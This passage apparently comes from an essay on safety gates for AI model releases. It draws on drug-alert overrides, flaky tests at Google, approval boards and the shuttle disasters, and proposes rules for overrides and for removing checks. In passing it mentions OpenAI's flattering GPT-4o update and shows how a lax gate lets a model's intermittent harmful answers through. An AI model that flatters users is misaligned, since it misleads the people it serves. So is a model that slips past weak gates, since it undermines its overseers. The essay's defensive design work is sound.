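That is 81% at the original threshold. The stricter threshold does better only if v stays below about 15%, so a fairly small rise in careless overrides would cancel the gain.

A high override rate doesn't prove that anyone is careless. Reviewers who never made a mistake would still override 73% of the blocks at the original threshold and 84% at the stricter one, because that many are false. A company needs to know how many of its overrides were wrong, which is much harder to find out than the override rate.

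### Drug-safety alerts

Hospitals have the most data on overrides. When a doctor enters a prescription, software can warn about an allergy, a wrong dose or a dangerous combination of drugs, and the doctor can usually override the warning. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found almost the same range, 46.2% to 96.2%.

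Many of these overrides were correct. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists or doctors usually checked a set of overrides against published guidelines and judged from 29.4% to 100% of them appropriate. Overrides of allergy alerts were mostly appropriate (63.4% to 100%), while the figures for drug interaction alerts ranged from 0% to 95%. Only five of the 23 studies looked at harm to patients, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more harmful drug reactions.

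*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* gives a rough idea of how many real warnings clinicians override. It covered 24,849 interaction alerts in primary care practices, where someone had already screened out many of the unimportant ones. Clinicians accepted 40%. The researchers reviewed 496 of the overrides and judged 68.2% appropriate. If that share held for all the overrides, and every accepted alert deserved acceptance, clinicians overrode about a third of the warnings that mattered. The true share could well be lower, because the 496 overrides came from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often.

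None of this shows that false alarms caused the wrong overrides, since a busy doctor might ignore a correct warning even without them. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites more direct evidence from research in which clinicians' acceptance of alerts fell by about 30% with each additional alert in a patient's visit.

One published case shows false blocks leading to a missed risk. Fierce Healthcare's *Study: Half of CDS prescription alert overrides are inappropriate* describes a two-year-old boy with a recorded allergy to one family of antibiotics. Hospital staff overrode more than 100 allergy alerts to give him other medicines. Then a new allergy went into his record, and staff who were used to overriding his alerts kept giving him an unsuitable drug. The confusion contributed to his decline, and he later died.

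### Unreliable tests at Google

Software engineers call a test "flaky" if it can both pass and fail on the same code. In *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, Micco (2016) reported that about 1.5% of Google's test runs gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of its tests were flaky to some degree. Google required every test in a project to pass before it accepted a change or released the project. An average project had about 1,000 tests, so Micco expected about 15 to fail because of flakiness. If those failures were independent, all 1,000 tests would pass less than once in three million attempts.

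At Google, when a passing test started to fail, a flaky test was involved about 84% of the time. Some of those failures were real, because a flaky test can also catch a genuine bug, but developers got used to blaming the test. Micco writes that people quite commonly ignored real failures in flaky tests, and that some developers dismissed a failure and later found that their own code had caused it. *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021) describes the same sequence, which ends with developers merging code that contains real faults. Micco doesn't say how many real failures people ignored, so we can't tell from Google's figures how much damage followed.

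Google later reported that about 63,000 tests, less than 2% of the total, had a flaky run in a given week. That isn't necessarily an improvement on 16%, because a test that has a flaky run once every few months would count as flaky but would rarely be included in a single week's count.

One of Google's remedies was to let developers mark a test as flaky, after which it reported a failure only if it failed three times in a row. This reduces false blocks, but a 15-minute test then takes 45 minutes to report a real fault. It can also hide intermittent faults. A bug that makes a test fail half the time would cause three failures in a row only one time in eight.

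Blocking an AI model only after it fails a safety test several times in a row would be a bad rule, because a model can answer the same request safely on one attempt and harmfully on the next. If a model gives a harmful answer to a request 30% of the time, a gate that blocks it only after three harmful answers in a row would pass it 97% of the time. Testers who rerun a safety test should count every result, including the failures that came before a pass.

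Google had a tool that automatically removed very flaky tests from the gate and prompted developers to fix them. Micco warns that removing these tests could easily hide a real bug.

### Approval boards

Many companies respond to failures by adding another layer of approval, often by a board or senior manager outside the team. DORA, a Google Cloud research group that studies software delivery, examined this practice in *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*. Respondents whose organisations required such approval for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group, which released software rarely and took longest to recover from failures. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower share of failed changes.

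A possible explanation, which its data supported, is that when approval is slow, teams save up their changes and release them in large batches, which are more likely to break something.

The survey can't show what caused what, because its almost 1,000 respondents each described their own organisation at a single point in time. DORA recruited them through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so the sample probably over-represents people who already knew DORA's ideas. DORA also says that organisations often add approvals after releases go wrong, so failures may lead to approval boards as well as result from them.

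The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) analysed more than a million technology changes that financial firms made in 2019. Its report, *Implementing technology change*, found that approval boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. Major changes caused incidents 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes. The FCA questioned whether the boards were much use as a safeguard.

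A high approval rate is weak evidence against a board, because even a perfect board would approve most changes if few of them were bad. A board that rejects nothing is more worrying when about 1 in 26 major changes goes wrong. But the FCA also found that firms with longer-established governance had fewer incidents. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports a similar split in a separate survey. Sending every change to a board was not linked to fewer failures, but effective change management was strongly linked to more reliable services. Oversight can evidently help even if a distant board that reviews everything doesn't.

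DORA's findings are very limited evidence about rare, severe AI risks. The lowest failure rate that respondents could choose was 0–15%, so a company where one change in ten fails and a company where one in 10,000 fails would give the same answer. The survey also measured how often changes failed, but not how much harm the failures did. A board that delayed 50 releases and prevented the theft of one frontier model would therefore appear in this survey to have slowed releases with no benefit.

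DORA's *Streamlining change approval* warns that when every change goes through the same process, people can't give the risky ones enough attention. This is as true of model releases as of ordinary software.

### Challenger and the growth of exceptions

People can also get used to real warnings when nothing bad follows. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The O-rings, rubber seals meant to keep hot gas inside the joints of the booster rockets, had failed. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. Under pressure from NASA, Thiokol's managers overruled them, and the shuttle took off at 36°F.

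In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the launch was a mistake by people following their organisation's rules, not the misconduct she had expected to find in the records. She describes the steps that led to it in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*. Hot gas had damaged O-rings on a previous flight. Engineers tested the problem, thought they understood it and accepted it. The damage recurred, but each time a second O-ring held, and NASA waived the requirement that should have ruled such damage out. With every safe return, the amount of damage that seemed acceptable grew. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance.

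By the night before the launch, the objecting engineers had to overturn an accepted judgement, and they didn't have the data to do it. In effect, the burden of proof had moved to them from the people who wanted to launch.

In *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, Meiksins (1997) finds most of this persuasive but thinks that Vaughan goes too far in clearing the managers. Showing that people followed the rules doesn't show that they acted in good faith, and her argument "tends to assume what needs to be proven". She also had limited information about events at Thiokol, where engineers may have been more worried than the records suggest. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, accused some NASA and Thiokol staff of untruthful behaviour, though Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* notes that he was referring to their behaviour in the days and months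 after the disaster.

A company designing a gate needs rules that limit exceptions, whichever side of that dispute is right. If Vaughan is right, honest people can gradually accept more risk without noticing. If her critics are right, people who do notice the added risk can use a long list of past exceptions to justify accepting it.

The safe flights were also weaker evidence than they seemed. By the rule of three, even 20 safe flights in a row are compatible with a failure rate of about 1 in 7. And NASA was in effect counting near misses as successes when flights came back with damaged seals.

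NASA made a similar mistake in 2003, when insulating foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces an email in which a flight director told the crew, "We have seen this same phenomenon on several other flights", and added that there was no concern about re-entry. The damaged wing broke up on the way down, and the crew died.

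Doctors use the same reasoning. In the review by Poly and colleagues, "patients have tolerated before" was one of the most common reasons for overrides. It is often a good reason, because a patient who has taken a drug without an allergic reaction probably isn't allergic to it. It is much worse when the result depends on chance or on changing conditions, such as the temperature at launch. If OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update had happened to go well, the decision to release it despite experts' unease would have become a reassuring precedent for the next release.

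### Rules for overrides

NASA's safety waivers piled up partly because they rarely expired. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* (Kelly, 2005) reports that NASA had 1,672 waivers for flaws in critical systems at Columbia's last launch, twice as many as at Challenger's. A two-year review later cut the total across all kinds of waiver from nearly 6,000 to about 500. Many of the waivers were for parts that no longer flew, and some were duplicates. Investigators had complained that there were so many old waivers that managers couldn't see all the risks they were accepting.

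An override should therefore cover one candidate or one short period, and end automatically. But renewal can become as routine as the original override. To prevent this, a company could require new evidence for each renewal and allow only two. After that, it would have to fix the problem or openly change the rule. The Columbia investigators also wanted an independent group, not the shuttle's own managers, to grant waivers. The same arrangement would suit overrides of serious AI risks.

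Each override should also have a written reason, but asking for one isn't enough. AHRQ PSNet's *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug–drug interaction alerts* (2011) summarises a study in which 53% of prescribers gave no clinical justification. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that clinicians at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts, and that 37.7% had no recorded reason. If the software requires a reason, people can choose whichever one closes the window fastest.

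A reason for overriding a block is more useful if someone can check it later. "Will monitor" is one of the most common reasons doctors give for overriding alerts. If an AI team overrides a block by promising extra monitoring, the company can check a week later whether the monitoring is running and cancel the override if it isn't.

### Reducing the number of false blocks

A company can also cap the number of false blocks each team faces. Google applies a similar cap to each check instead of each team, by disabling code checks that developers too often find unhelpful. A team's cap needs to account for how many changes it submits. At a false-block rate of 5%, a team with 20 acceptable changes a month can expect one false block, and a team with 200 can expect ten. Someone other than the blocked team should decide which blocks were false.

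Exceeding the cap should require the people who run the gate to improve it, but it shouldn't automatically loosen a gate that guards against severe risks.

Sorting blocks into separate queues by severity keeps serious ones from getting lost among minor ones. A hospital described in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* divided its alerts into three levels.

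| Level | Alerts | Share intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The top level worked well, perhaps partly because fewer than 3% of alerts were in it. If teams could mark every worry as severe, that queue would soon work no better than the others. The bottom row shows that a serious problem filed there by mistake would almost certainly go through, so someone should regularly check a random sample of the lowest queue for misplaced alerts.

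Hiring more reviewers allows more time for each block. In the invented example, reviewing each of the 117 blocks at the stricter threshold for a full hour would take 50 more hours. If reviewers then overrode only 10% of the correct blocks, 2.9 unacceptable candidates would get through instead of 5.8. That is a good use of 50 hours if a missed risk costs $200,000. But extra time doesn't make the blocks more accurate, and reviewers who almost never find a real problem may stop looking hard however long they have. Planting known faults among the blocks would show whether reviewers are still paying attention.

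### When to remove a check

People may not agree on which checks never change a decision and so seem worth removing. van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, asked 18 doctors and 6 pharmacists about 24 drug-interaction alerts that accounted for 72% of the interaction overrides in one month. Most wanted to turn some alerts off, but at most 13 of the 24 respondents agreed that any given alert could safely be turned off across the whole hospital. Doctors in different specialties knew different things and monitored their patients differently. A developer may likewise do better to switch off a check for the teams that don't need it than to remove it everywhere.

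Some checks that raise false alarms only need repair. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert that appeared when doctors opened a patient's medication review before the pharmacists had finished their part. Changing when the alert appears would remove the false alarms and keep the check.

The main argument against removing a check that rarely fires is that it may guard against a rare disaster. Suppose a check costs $500 per candidate and would catch half of all disasters of a kind that costs $50 million. It is worth running if the chance of such a disaster is above 1 in 50,000 per candidate. If it has not fired in 2,000 candidates, the rule of three shows only that it would fire on fewer than about 1 in 670, so the lack of firings is no reason to remove it. A check that never fires also doesn't cause alert fatigue,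 because it never interrupts anyone.

People can defend almost any check by imagining a disaster it might prevent, so a company should test the check by planting the kind of fault it is meant to catch. If the check misses the fault, it gives false comfort and needs to be repaired or replaced.

A check may also deter people from submitting bad work, but the gate's records won't show this benefit. For minor, repairable faults, the company can test for it by announcing that it has dropped the check for some randomly chosen teams, then comparing how many faults later audits find in teams with and without the check. It shouldn't run this experiment on checks for dangerous capabilities.

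| Check | Minor, repairable harm | Severe or irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fires often and is usually wrong | Repair it, make it advisory or remove it | Keep it, find better evidence and add reviewers |
| Almost never fires | Remove it if another check catches the same planted faults | Keep it and plant faults regularly |

Before removing a check, the company can leave it running in shadow mode for a few months. If the check flags a change that later causes an incident, and no other check caught the problem, the company should put it back.
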